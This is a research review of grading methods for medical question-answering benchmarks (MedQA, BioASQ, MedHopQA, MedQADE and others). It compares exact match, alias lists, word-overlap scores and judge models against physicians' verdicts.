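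None of these results is for MedQA's test questions alone. Together they suggest that string-matching rules understate accuracy on MedQA-style open questions by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, with larger gaps under stricter rules.

### FreeMedQA and the cost of losing the options

The best-known test of how question format affects scores in medicine is FreeMedQA, which pairs multiple-choice questions with free-response versions. *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B in both formats. The models scored an average of 39.43 points lower on the free-response questions. People also took the test in both formats, and their scores fell by 22.29 points. The study later appeared in *Scientific Reports* as *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education*.

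The 39.43 points are a format effect measured with a judge model, not a grading gap, because the two scores come from different responses.

The human result helps to interpret the fall in the models' scores, because people also lose the help of the options and a strict grader could also mark down their wording. If these two effects lower human and model scores by about the same amount, they account for more than half of the models' fall. The other 17 points would reflect the models' extra dependence on the options, though this is only approximate because people and models may have started from different scores.

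The team also hid progressively more of each question. With the whole question hidden, the models still averaged 6.70 points above chance on the multiple-choice version, and GPT-4o reached 37.34%, so models can get some marks from the options alone. Free-response accuracy was close to zero, which means the grader rarely accepted an answer from a model that had not seen the question. This result does not show how the grader handled near misses, such as a closely related diagnosis.

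Nananukul and Kejriwal's more recent models also lost a lot of accuracy without the options. These are their results for all 1,273 MedQA questions, with letters graded against the key and free text graded by Claude Sonnet 5:

| Model | With options | Without options | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 76.5% | 18.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | 70.2% | 24.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% | 56.1% | 35.9 |
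| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% | 55.2% | 36.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.8% | 65.6% | 23.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5% | 43.1% | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 35.1% | 32.4 |
| Mean of all 12 models | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 |

Removing the answer options changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. MedGemma 27B, which Google trained for medicine, was 3.2 points ahead of Mistral Large 3 with the options but 9.5 points behind without them. GPT-5.6 Luna tied with Qwen 3.7 Plus when the options were given but led by 6.3 points without them.

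Part of the fall could come from the judge rejecting correct answers. The expert agreed with all 25 rejections in the sample, but with so few cases, the true error rate among rejections could be as high as about 11% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The judge rejected about half of all answers, so false rejections could account for up to 5.5 points of the 31.3-point average fall across the three benchmarks.

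Some questions also become unfair without their options. "Which of the following is true?", for example, has many right answers when the list of four is removed. The researchers withheld the options from every question, and a judge would reject a true statement that differed from the stored answer. This may partly explain why accuracy fell further on MedMCQA (35.6 points) than on MedQA.

### Why ReMedQA's models lost less

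Cocchieri and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the final sentence of each question so that it made sense on its own, and tried to remove questions that depended on the list of answer options. They kept 1,259 of the 1,273 MedQA questions but only about 3,000 of the 4,183 from MedMCQA, from which they sampled 1,000. They also included medical questions from MMLU but left out PubMedQA.

A judge model, Qwen3-32B, first compares the free-text answer with the original options and picks the one it matches, or reports no clear match. The answer counts as correct if the judge picks only the correct option, and as wrong if it picks several. When there is no clear match, a stronger judge, normally Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides whether the answer is still correct, for example because it differs from the correct option only in how specific it is.

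For strong models, removing the options made much less difference than in the other two studies. GPT-5 mini scored about 90% with the standard options and about 86% in free text. Smaller models often did better without the options. Llama3-Med42-8B, a medical model, scored about 72% in free text and at most about 66% in any multiple-choice version.

MedGemma 4B's results vary widely between studies. In ReMedQA, it scored about 70% in free text and no more than about 65% with options. On Nananukul and Kejriwal's three benchmarks, its score fell from 78.8% with options to 38.8% without them. The question sets and prompts differ, so grading cannot explain the whole discrepancy, but it probably contributes. For example, if the reference is "breaks in double-stranded DNA", the other options concern proteins and cell membranes, and the model answers "DNA damage", a judge given only the reference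 may reject the answer as too vague. A judge that picks the closest option, as in ReMedQA, will probably choose the correct one, so a vague answer can be marked correct.

The researchers checked both steps. With 95.5% agreement on the choice of option, the open-ended score could be off by about 4 points if all the mistakes went the same way, though the researchers found no bias toward any option letter. A medical expert reviewed 200 of the cases with no clear match and found the second judge fully correct on about 81% and partly acceptable on another 7%. Such cases made up at most 10% of the answers in each dataset, so errors at this step could move a score by no more than about 2 points. These checks show that the judges mostly applied the method as intended, but not whether a vague answer should count as correct because it is closer to the right option than to three wrong ones.

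### Answer matching in place of multiple choice

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* argues for replacing multiple-choice tests with free-text questions and a judge that compares each answer with the reference. The paper reports that multiple-choice accuracy and the verdicts of judges without a reference answer both agreed poorly with human grading. The latter result supports keeping the reference in the judge's prompt.

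The medical results support part of this argument. GPT-4o scored 37.34% with the whole question hidden, which shows that choosing the correct letter does not always require medical knowledge. Some of the leading models in ReMedQA exceeded 50% in a similar test. Multiple choice also makes small models look closer to large ones. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's three benchmarks, the larger model from each company led the smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with answer options and 13.4 points without them.

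Free-text questions do not solve the problem of models having seen a benchmark before. The same researchers showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models managed this for about a quarter of the questions. The models were more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, by 14.5 points without the options and 7.4 points with them. This may be because easier questions are easier to reconstruct, and the team found no sign that models had memorised the questions word for word.

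Answer matching also makes the score depend on how much detail is required for a match, as the two results for MedGemma 4B suggest. Scoring by letter avoids this because the options already set the level of detail. Evaluators who switch to free text have to set it themselves, preferably in the judge's prompt and before they see any answers.

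## BioASQ and similar tasks: short answers with many correct names

BioASQ's factoid and list questions have never had answer options. After the systems have answered, experts add names they had missed to the reference answers. BioASQ therefore scores the same answers twice by the same rules, first against the original reference answers and then against the revised ones. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how much they depend on the alias list alone.

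### How BioASQ turns names into scores

For each factoid question, a system returns up to five names, starting with the one it is most confident about. BioASQ computes three figures from these lists. Strict accuracy is the share of questions for which the first name is correct. Lenient accuracy is the share for which any of the five is correct. Mean reciprocal rank, the official measure, gives a question 1 point if the first correct name is in first place, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, with 0 if no name is correct:

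MRR = (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of questions and *r* is the position of the first correct name. The table shows three made-up questions.

| Reference answer | Names returned, in order | Position of first correct name | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| tuberculosis | tuberculosis | 1 | 1 |
| cereblon | DDB1, cereblon | 2 | 0.5 |
| adalimumab | Humira, infliximab | None | 0 |

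Strict accuracy is 33%, lenient accuracy is 67% and MRR is 0.50. If an expert then adds the brand name "Humira" as a synonym for adalimumab, strict accuracy rises to 67%, lenient accuracy to 100% and MRR to 0.83.

Of the three measures, strict accuracy is the closest to exact match with an alias list, because it counts only one guess. Lenient accuracy allows up to five guesses, which can change the ranking of systems. In one set of 27 factoid questions from 2025, UniTor_2 scored 70.4% on both measures, while Fleming-3 scored 37.0% on strict accuracy and 74.1% on lenient accuracy. Nentidis and colleagues report that the Fleming-3 team combined the answers of several language models to include as many correct names as possible. A judge model that accepted any response containing the right name would reward the same strategy.

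For a list question, precision is the share of returned names that are on the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the system returned. F1 combines the two, and BioASQ averages it over questions. Two synonyms for the same entity count once.

Adding a synonym to a reference list never lowers a system's score, but adding a new entity can. Suppose the reference list has four genes. System A returns three genes, two of which are on the list, so its F1 is 0.57. System B returns two genes, both on the list, and gets 0.67. An expert then decides that A's third gene is also correct and adds it, along with one found by another system, bringing the list to six genes. A's F1 rises to 0.67 and B's falls to 0.50, even though both of B's genes are still correct.

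BioASQ scores yes/no questions by macro-F1. In the same 2025 set, a team from the University of Aveiro submitted "yes" for all 17 yes/no questions and got 58.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.37. BioASQ ranks systems on exact answers by their average rank across the yes/no, factoid and list questions.

### The same answers before and after expert revision

The 2025 competition, Task 13b, had four batches of 85 questions. In phase B, systems received articles and passages that experts had selected, and had 24 hours to answer. The overview by Nentidis and co-authors gives preliminary phase B scores for the second batch, which had 17 yes/no, 27 factoid and 19 list questions. At that point the experts had not finished their revisions.

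BioASQ's *Task 13b* results page has later scores for the same batch. These scores almost certainly come from after the experts' revision, because the page also includes the experts' ratings of the paragraph answers, and the scores changed in the directions a revision would produce. Of the 50 systems in the preliminary table, 41 appear under recognisable names in the later one. The table below shows five of them and BioASQ's baseline, an older system the organisers run for comparison.

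| System | Yes/no accuracy | Factoid strict accuracy | Factoid lenient accuracy | List recall | List F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTor_2 | 94.1% → 88.2% | 70.4% → 74.1% | 70.4% → 74.1% | 0.47 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.35 |
| config-4 | 100% → 94.1% | 59.3% → 63.0% | 63.0% → 70.4% | 0.54 → 0.45 | 0.49 → 0.44 |
| Fleming-3 | 100% → 94.1% | 37.0% → 40.7% | 74.1% → 77.8% | 0.55 → 0.46 | 0.52 → 0.46 |
| dmiip2024_4 | 100% → 94.1% | 55.6% → 55.6% | 63.0% → 66.7% | 0.63 → 0.50 | 0.62 → 0.53 |
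| UR-IW-3 | 88.2% → 82.4% | 51.9% → 51.9% | 55.6% → 66.7% | 0.68 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.48 |
| BioASQ baseline | 47.1% → 52.9% | 18.5% → 18.5% | 44.4% → 44.4% | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.25 → 0.22 |

No system's factoid scores fell. Strict accuracy rose for 19 of the 41 systems, and lenient accuracy rose for 26. The experts therefore seem to have added accepted names without removing any that affected the scores. Most of the gains in strict accuracy were one question each, which is worth 3.7 points in a batch of 27. Mean strict accuracy across the 41 systems rose by about two points, to 51%.

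Two points is small compared with the 20 to 40 points by which string matching seems to understate accuracy on open MedQA-style questions. BioASQ's conditions favour string matching because experts write synonyms in advance, systems can copy names from the supplied passages, and teams can learn the expected style from thousands of earlier questions. The two-point estimate is also rough. For a system that answers 70% of factoid questions correctly, the standard error on 27 questions is about 9 points, and many of the 41 systems are variants from the same team that gain or lose on the same question.

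The list scores moved the other way. Recall and F1 fell for all 41 systems, by averages of 0.08 and 0.04, while precision rose for 30 of them. This is the expected pattern if the experts added many new entities that some systems had found and most had missed. The revision also changed the order at the top. On list F1, dmiip2024_4 led dmiip2024 by 0.014 before the revision and trailed it by 0.010 afterwards.

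The original lists were incomplete, so they made each system's coverage look better than it was. They also caused some correct names to be scored as wrong, so a fall in list F1 does not mean that the first scores were too generous to individual names. A judge model that compared answers with the original lists would also have overestimated coverage, because it had no way to count the correct entities missing from them.

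After the revision, all 41 systems had one fewer correct yes/no answer, and the baseline had one more. Before it, 21 systems had perfect yes/no scores, and none did afterwards. The simplest explanation is that the experts changed one reference answer from "yes" to "no". Aveiro's all-"yes" submissions support this, because they matched 11 of the 17 reference answers in the preliminary results for another phase of the same batch, but only 10 in the later phase B results.

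That change did not involve naming. Exact match and a judge that followed the reference would both have accepted "yes" before the revision and rejected it afterwards. All 41 systems had answered "yes" from the supplied passages, so either they all made the same mistake or the revised answer is debatable. The second batch was probably not the only one affected, because the overview mentions perfect yes/no scores in batches 1, 2 and 4, while the later tables show them in batches 1, 3 and 4.

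A much larger loss occurred on yes/no questions in the first batch, probably because of a formatting or software fault. Five systems, three with names beginning "deepseek32b" and two named "phaseB", scored 29.4%, exactly what a system would get by answering "no" to everything. In the second batch, systems with the same five names scored between 82.4% and 94.1%. Experts rated the five systems' paragraph answers in the first batch between 4.45 and 4.53 out of 5 for completeness, close to the best in the competition. The systems evidently could answer the questions, so a judge that read the paragraphs might have recovered many of the correct answers.

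### What a judge model might change on BioASQ

No published study appears to have graded the same BioASQ factoid answers both by exact match and with a judge model. The closest substitute is the experts' revision of the alias list, which adds human judgment to exact match. If a judge model accepted exactly the same first-choice names as the experts, its score in the second batch would be about two points higher than exact match with the original list and equal to exact match with the revised list.

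The gap could be wider for a new model tested on old BioASQ questions. The experts read only the names that competing systems submitted, so the list may lack a correct name that none of them used, which favors the original competitors over later models. List questions carry a similar risk, because a new model loses precision when it gives a correct gene that no competitor submitted.

A judge model might also accept answers that the experts did not intend to credit. Under BioASQ's specifications, experts are supposed to add missed synonyms. A narrower term such as "MDR-TB" is not a synonym for "tuberculosis", but some judge prompts allow more specific answers.

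Ngo and colleagues' gap of at least 30 points does not settle the matter, because their generated questions had no expert-written synonyms.

As on PubMedQA, scores depend heavily on the documents that systems receive. In the preliminary results for the second batch, UniTor_2 scored 70.4% on strict accuracy with the experts' passages and 37.0% in phase A+, where systems had to find their own.

### MedHopQA and its two official scores

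MedHopQA comes closer to the comparison that BioASQ lacks, because its organisers published two automatic scores for the same short answers. The US National Library of Medicine ran it in 2025 as part of BioCreative IX, a competition for biomedical text-processing systems. *Overview of the MedHopQA track at BioCreative IX* (2025) describes 1,000 questions about diseases, genes and chemicals, mostly related to rare diseases. Each question requires combining facts from two linked Wikipedia pages. Systems had to answer in at most three words and could add a longer explanation. Thirteen teams made 48 official submissions.

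The first score is exact match. The second is a concept-level score, which gives credit for naming the right biomedical concept in different words. The organisers compute it with MedCPT, a biomedical text-embedding model. They do not use a judge model to grade whether each answer to the question is correct, so the difference between the two scores is not a grading gap as defined here. This difference can still indicate how often exact match rejects answers because of their wording.

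| Result | Exact match | Concept-level score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best test scores | 87.3% | 89.3% | 2.0 |
| Organisers' baseline, without worked examples | 60.2% | 67.4% | 7.2 |
| Abdel-Salam and colleagues, validation data | About 50% | About 80% | About 30 |
| Abdel-Salam and colleagues, test, trained on short and long answers | 20% | 31.2% | 11.2 |
| Abdel-Salam and colleagues, test, trained on short answers | 0% | 11.4% | 11.4 |
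| Abdel-Salam and colleagues, test, trained on long answers | 0% | 22.5% | 22.5 |

The baseline's 7.2-point difference describes a single system, but the 2.0-point difference between the best two scores may compare different submissions. The organisers call the best concept-level result an F1 score, so it may include partial credit and may differ from the share of questions answered correctly.

The differences are largest for the systems that have the most trouble producing a short answer. Two of the three models that Abdel-Salam and colleagues trained got no exact matches on the test but still earned some concept-level credit. The validation result is harder to interpret because the paper lists the development set as 45 questions in one place and 1,000 in another. With 45 questions, each would be worth 2.2 points.

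The same team's exact-match score later rose from 20% to 49%, which is more than the 11.2-point difference between the two scores for the original answers. Unless the new prompt also produced better answers, the concept-level score must have been too low for long ones.

### Did MedHopQA's exact match use an alias list?

Sources describe the official exact-match rule differently. The organisers' 2025 overview calls it strict string-to-string matching, and *UETQuintet at BioCreative IX -- MedHopQA* (2026), a participating team's paper, also describes a string comparison. Abdel-Salam and her co-authors say the rule included normalisation and "basic synonym resolution". Another participant's paper, *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA*, says the official scorer compared each answer with accepted synonyms and normalised variants of the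 reference, and that the organisers had not released the list.

The organisers' later paper, *MedHopQA* (2026), supports the second account. It says that the reference answers come with synonym sets for both kinds of scoring, taken from MONDO, a catalogue of diseases, and from two databases of gene and species names. The 2025 score was therefore most likely exact match with an alias list, and "strict" meant that an answer had to equal one of the accepted strings.

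The ensemble system's team could not use the hidden list, so for its own experiments it lowercased the strings, removed articles and compared them directly. The team describes the result as a conservative lower bound on the official score. That result is not directly comparable with another team's official score, because the two come from different graders with the same name.

If the official scorer already accepted known synonyms, the baseline's 7.2-point difference reflects names and formats missing from its synonym list, plus any wrong answers that MedCPT placed too close to the reference. Plain string matching would probably have produced a larger difference. Separating the two causes would require human verdicts on the disputed answers.

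Wording remained a problem even with an alias list. *MedHopper*, another system tested on MedHopQA, improved from 43% to 55% under the official exact-match rule, but synonyms, abbreviations and different levels of detail caused many of its remaining failures. When the retrieved text contained several names for one concept, small changes to the system's components could change which name it returned. Turning off certain checks could also make it return the wrong type of answer, such as a chromosome band when the expected answer was the chromosome.

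The organisers kept the reference answers hidden and placed the 1,000 scored questions among 10,000 published ones so that teams could not easily tune their systems to the test or train on its answers. As a result, outsiders cannot regrade their own responses with the official rule or try a judge model on the same references.

### Word overlap and expert ratings for paragraph answers

BioASQ's paragraph answers are too long for exact match, so the organisers use ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores, alongside expert ratings. ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences that an answer shares with a reference paragraph. If the reference is "statins reduce atrial fibrillation", which contains three such sequences, the answer "atrial fibrillation falls with statins" shares only one, so its ROUGE-2 recall is 1/3 even though the meaning is nearly the same. ROUGE-SU4 also counts single words and pairs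 of words a short distance apart.

Experts rate answers from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria, including completeness and readability. According to the specifications, the expert who wrote a question should also rate the answers to it. The organisers recognised as early as 2013 that ROUGE scores might not match these ratings well with only one reference paragraph per question. The results pages for 2025 and 2026 (BioASQ's *Task 14b*) both warn that good ROUGE scores do not always mean good expert ratings.

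*BIT.UA at BioASQ 13B* (Jonker, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of ranking for the Aveiro team's 40 entries in the previous year's competition. The table shows five entries whose two rankings differed greatly.

| 2024 entry | Rank by ROUGE F1 | Rank by ROUGE recall | Rank by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase A+, batch 2, system 3 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Phase A+, batch 2, system 2 | 17 | 1 | 7 |
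| Phase A+, batch 4, system 3 | 20 | 23 | 3 |
| Phase B, batch 1, system 2 | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Phase B, batch 2, system 1 | 26 | 1 | 20 |

These are extreme cases, but whole groups of entries also ranked differently under ROUGE and the experts. The team's five phase A+ entries in the fourth batch ranked between 16th and 23rd by ROUGE F1, and between 3rd and 9th by the experts. The team had tried to maximise ROUGE recall that year, and found that this did not lead to the best expert ratings. Summarising the answers to shorten them lowered recall but improved the expert ratings.

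The 2025 ratings show one reason for the disagreement. In the second batch, the system deepseek32b-f had a ROUGE-2 recall of 0.23, and IISR's second submission had 0.31. Experts rated deepseek32b-f more complete (4.59 against 4.06) but less readable (4.16 against 4.62). ROUGE recall put the two systems in the wrong order for completeness. Because the experts' two rankings were opposite, no single overlap score could have matched both.

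Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. Most competitive systems in 2025 received expert ratings between about 4 and 4.6, so a few hundredths of a point could move a system several places. A disagreement of 17 places between ROUGE and the experts is still evidence against relying on ROUGE, but it does not mean the experts saw a large difference in quality.

Jonker and colleagues expected the same problem in 2025 and drew no conclusions from their preliminary ROUGE scores. In the fourth batch of phase B, two versions of their fine-tuned model ranked 6th and 7th by ROUGE-2 F1, with scores of 0.32 and 0.31. Two entries that merged several models' answers into a summary ranked 50th and 56th, with 0.15 and 0.12. The later expert ratings supported their caution, as all four entries averaged between 4.2 and 4.3 over the four criteria.

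The ROUGE scores had also changed by then. The fine-tuned models had dropped to about 0.2, and the two summary entries had risen to 0.18 and 0.16. This is most likely because the experts had added to the reference paragraphs, as they had to the lists of names. The fine-tuned models had probably learned to imitate the style of the original references, which raised their word overlap without making their answers better.

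## How far judge models agree with medical experts

Accepting answers that exact match rejects makes a judge model's score more accurate only if most of those answers are right. Researchers check this by having doctors or other experts grade some of the same answers and comparing the verdicts. Some judge models agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with one another, while others are wrong more often than right.

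### Raw agreement, kappa and the expert ceiling

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. It can be high even for a judge that rarely catches a wrong answer. Suppose an expert and a judge grade the same 200 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 176 | 4 | 180 |
| Expert rejects | 12 | 8 | 20 |
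| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

The judge and the expert agree on 184 of the 200 answers (92%). The judge accepts 176 of the 180 answers the expert marked correct, a sensitivity of 98%, but it also accepts 12 of the 20 the expert marked wrong, a false acceptance rate of 60%. Agreement is high despite these errors because only a tenth of the answers are wrong, so even a judge that accepted every answer would agree with the expert 90% of the time.

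Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two graders kept their overall acceptance rates but judged independently. In the example, the judge accepts 94% of the answers and the expert accepts 90%, so *p*ₑ is 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.852 and κ is 0.46. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On a widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial.

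Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are correct. A judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a false acceptance rate of 10% has a κ of 0.85 if half the answers are correct. If 90% are correct, κ falls to 0.74, even though the judge's error rates are the same and raw agreement rises from 92.5% to 94.5%. Values of κ from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. Kappa also does not show whether the judge's mistakes are mostly false rejections or false acceptances.

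Sensitivity and the false acceptance rate are more useful for interpreting a score, but few papers report both. Many give precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (another name for sensitivity). If a paper also includes raw agreement, readers can calculate the false acceptance rate.

Medical experts also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge model can match them. To estimate that limit fairly, agreement among experts has to be measured in the same way as agreement between models and experts. Agreement with a panel's majority is usually higher than agreement with one member, because the majority is less affected by individual mistakes.

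### Physician-level agreement on short German answers

The largest test of this kind is MedQADE, built from flashcards that German medical students use (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, 2026). Five models each filled in the blank in 3,800 questions, giving 19,000 answers. Ten physicians labelled the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. All ten graded the answers to 200 of the questions. Two graded the answers to each remaining question, and the tenth physician also graded any answer on which those two did not reach a verdict. Nine judge models then graded every answer by the same criteria. The physicians and the judge models all saw the reference answers.

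Physicians often disagreed, even on these short answers. On the 200 shared questions, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict 84.1% of the time on average, with a κ of 0.61. On the other questions, the first two physicians left 2,770 of 18,000 verdicts (15%) unsettled.

To set a fair upper limit for agreement, the team compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, and each judge model with the majority of all ten physicians.

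| Grader | Agreement with the physicians' majority | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Average physician | 88.3% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 84.5% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.0% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.8% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.2% | 0.33 |

Gemini 3 Flash was almost level with the average physician, though its κ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.75. The team searched for the combination of judges with the highest κ on these questions, and the best, a panel of five, beat Gemini 3 Flash alone by only 0.001.

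The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini graded all 19,000 answers. The two smallest judges abstained on 4% to 6% of answers, but Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less often on hard questions than on easy ones. The agreement figures exclude abstentions, so they do not penalise a judge for grading an answer that a physician would have declined to grade. They also slightly overstate the physicians' agreement, since they cover only the answers that the physicians felt able to grade.

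MedQADE also provides a rare comparison between strict string matching and physicians. The team selected 3,040 of the questions because none of the five models had reproduced the reference answer word for word, so raw string equality would give every model 0% on them. Physicians accepted 59.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to these questions and 15.9% of Gemma 3 4B's. This selection makes string matching look worse than it would on an ordinary sample, but the result confirms that physicians accept many of the answers it rejects. It also shows that strict matching can hide a large difference between a strong model and a weak one.

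### Stricter and more lenient judges on the same answers

A French study was much less favourable to judge models. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) had five models each answer the same 100 questions from MediQAl, the collection of French medical exams. A physician specialising in neurovascular medicine decided whether each of the 500 answers was equivalent to the reference, and the judge models did the same.

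The paper's precision, recall and agreement figures imply that the physician accepted 150 answers, or 30%. The other columns below follow from that number. The last column gives the share of answers that each judge accepted, which is the accuracy an evaluator using that judge would report.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False acceptance rate | Agreement | κ | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
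| GPT-5.1 | 32% | 4% | 76.6% | 0.33 | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 10% | 76.2% | 0.38 | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 56% | 13% | 77.6% | 0.45 | 26.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 72% | 28% | 71.8% | 0.39 | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 98% | 75% | 47.0% | 0.15 | 81.8% |

For the same 500 answers, the reported accuracy would range from 12.6% to 81.8%, depending on the judge. Most of this variation can't be seen in how often each judge agreed with the physician. For example, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same agreement rate, but Gemini accepted 38 more answers. A judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with the physician 70% of the time, less than eight percentage points below the best judge.

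GPT-5.1 rejected about two-thirds of the answers that the physician accepted. Even a strong judge can therefore give too low a score, as exact match can, by rejecting correct answers. Word-overlap measures did no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, had a correlation of 0.25 with the physician's verdicts, compared with 0.45 for the best judge. On general-knowledge questions, the best judge in Ho and colleagues' study reached a correlation of 0.85.

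Agreement also depended on which model wrote the answer, and judging errors that vary this way can reverse the ranking of the models being evaluated. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected correct answers more often when they came from a fine-tuned Llama model that wrote concisely. The Qwen judge did best on answers from Qwen models, while MedGemma 27B was more consistent across answering models.

The study's main weakness is that it relied on one physician. A second clinician regraded only ten answers and agreed on nine, but ten answers are too few to set an upper limit on the agreement to expect from a judge model. Some apparent errors may reflect one doctor's view of how complete an answer should be. The questions may also have been harder to grade than MedQADE's, where the answer only had to fill a blank.

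Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found a similar trade-off on questions about medical images. Their judges compared a model's written answer with the reference, without seeing the image. An expert then graded 125 of the 500 answers:

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.906 | 0.753 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.860 | 0.961 |
| GPT-5 | 0.956 | 0.558 |

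GPT-5 was again the strictest. It rejected some answers such as "no disease" when the reference was "none".

The 125 answers the expert read include every answer that at least one judge accepted, but only 35 of the 410 that all three rejected. Because the expert read every accepted answer, the precision figures hold for all 500 answers. The sensitivity figures may be too high, since some of the 375 unread answers may be correct. The false acceptance rates may also be too high, which would make the judges look worse than they are. Qwen3-4B accepted 12.5% of the wrong answers in the sample, but only about 1.5% of those in the full set if nearly all of the unread rejections were right.

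Byun and colleagues chose Qwen3-4B for their main results because it needed little compute and had strong medical knowledge for its size. They gave its high precision more weight than its lower sensitivity, because accepting wrong answers inflates a model's accuracy, while rejecting correct ones only makes the evaluation more conservative. This is reasonable for scoring a single model, but less so for comparing models, because the judge may reject correct answers from some models more often than from others.

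### Training a small judge

Small judge models appeal to hospitals and universities that cannot send data to a commercial service. Belmadani and colleagues tried to improve the weakest judge in their comparison, Phi-3.5 mini, with only 184 examples. The physician had graded 100 of them. The team added 42 wrong answers, made by swapping answers between examples, and 42 correct ones, made by having GPT-4o paraphrase the reference answers. They first trained the model to imitate the correct verdicts, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching them.

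| Version of Phi-3.5 mini | Sensitivity | False acceptance rate | Agreement | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 75% | 47.0% | 81.8% |
| After imitation | 91% | 62% | 54.2% | 70.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 63% | 25% | 71.4% | 36.6% |

The physician marked 30.0% of the answers correct. The judge's figure was 51.8 points higher before training and 6.6 points higher after it. The trained judge's performance also varied less with the source of the answer. But training mostly taught the judge to reject more answers. It lost about a third of its sensitivity, and its final agreement with the physician was barely above the 70% that a judge would get by rejecting every answer. The improvement in agreement was statistically significant, but the changes in F1 and in correlation with the physician were not.

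De Oliveira and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on far more data, about 27,000 pairs of answers. They tested it on tasks that included MedQA and PubMedQA, none of which used clinicians' verdicts. For the exam-style tasks, they paired a correct option with a wrong one and checked whether the judge chose the correct one. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning raised the share of right choices from 75% to 84% on calculating clinical values and extracting facts about trials, but by only two points on exam-style questions. Reinforcement learning alone made the judge six points worse on average.

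The trained model matched or beat much larger commercial models on the PubMedQA pairs, although the larger models were better overall. This is evidence that a small judge can learn to recognise a benchmark's recorded answer. It is weaker evidence about scoring free-text answers, because choosing between a right and a wrong option does not require deciding whether a doctor would accept an incomplete paraphrase.

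### Long answers and clinical documents

Judge models have more to assess in a long answer, such as omissions, advice and tone. Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) gathered 16,041 expert ratings of answers about skin conditions, wounds and general health for *MORQA*, a collection of patients' questions in English and Chinese. They measured how closely automatic scores followed the experts' ratings. The figures below are for overall quality in English, and each is an average of three correlation coefficients. BERTScore compares texts by the similarity of their word embeddings.

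| Grader | Skin conditions | General health | Wounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

All three judges clearly beat ROUGE-L, but they had little or no lead over BERTScore except on wounds. On Chinese medical dialogues, BERTScore beat the best judge (0.36 to 0.30). Correlations of about 0.4 are too low to trust a judge's score for an individual answer. Agreement also varied by criterion. On skin conditions, Gemini's correlation with the dermatologists was 0.39 for factual accuracy and 0.23 for completeness, which fits the earlier finding that judges are better at spotting wrong answers than incomplete ones.

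Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, examined what would change if a judge model replaced the experts. They gave six open-weight judges three kinds of task using documents from a German university hospital: rating summaries on several scales, choosing the better of two discharge summaries, and looking for errors in letters to cancer patients. For each task, they then took a judge and prompt that matched the experts relatively well and replaced the experts' verdicts with the judge's.

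| Task | Result of replacing the experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a summary | 57.2% of ratings changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Choosing the better summary | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Finding major or critical errors | 10% of errors missed | 5% to 18% |

The first figure may be less bad than it sounds, because it counts a one-point move on a five-point scale as a change. On summaries of nursing notes, most judges' average error was no worse than the human benchmark. But the changes were lopsided, because the judge tended to overrate summaries' accuracy and conciseness and underrate their thoroughness. Averaging over many summaries would therefore not remove the error.

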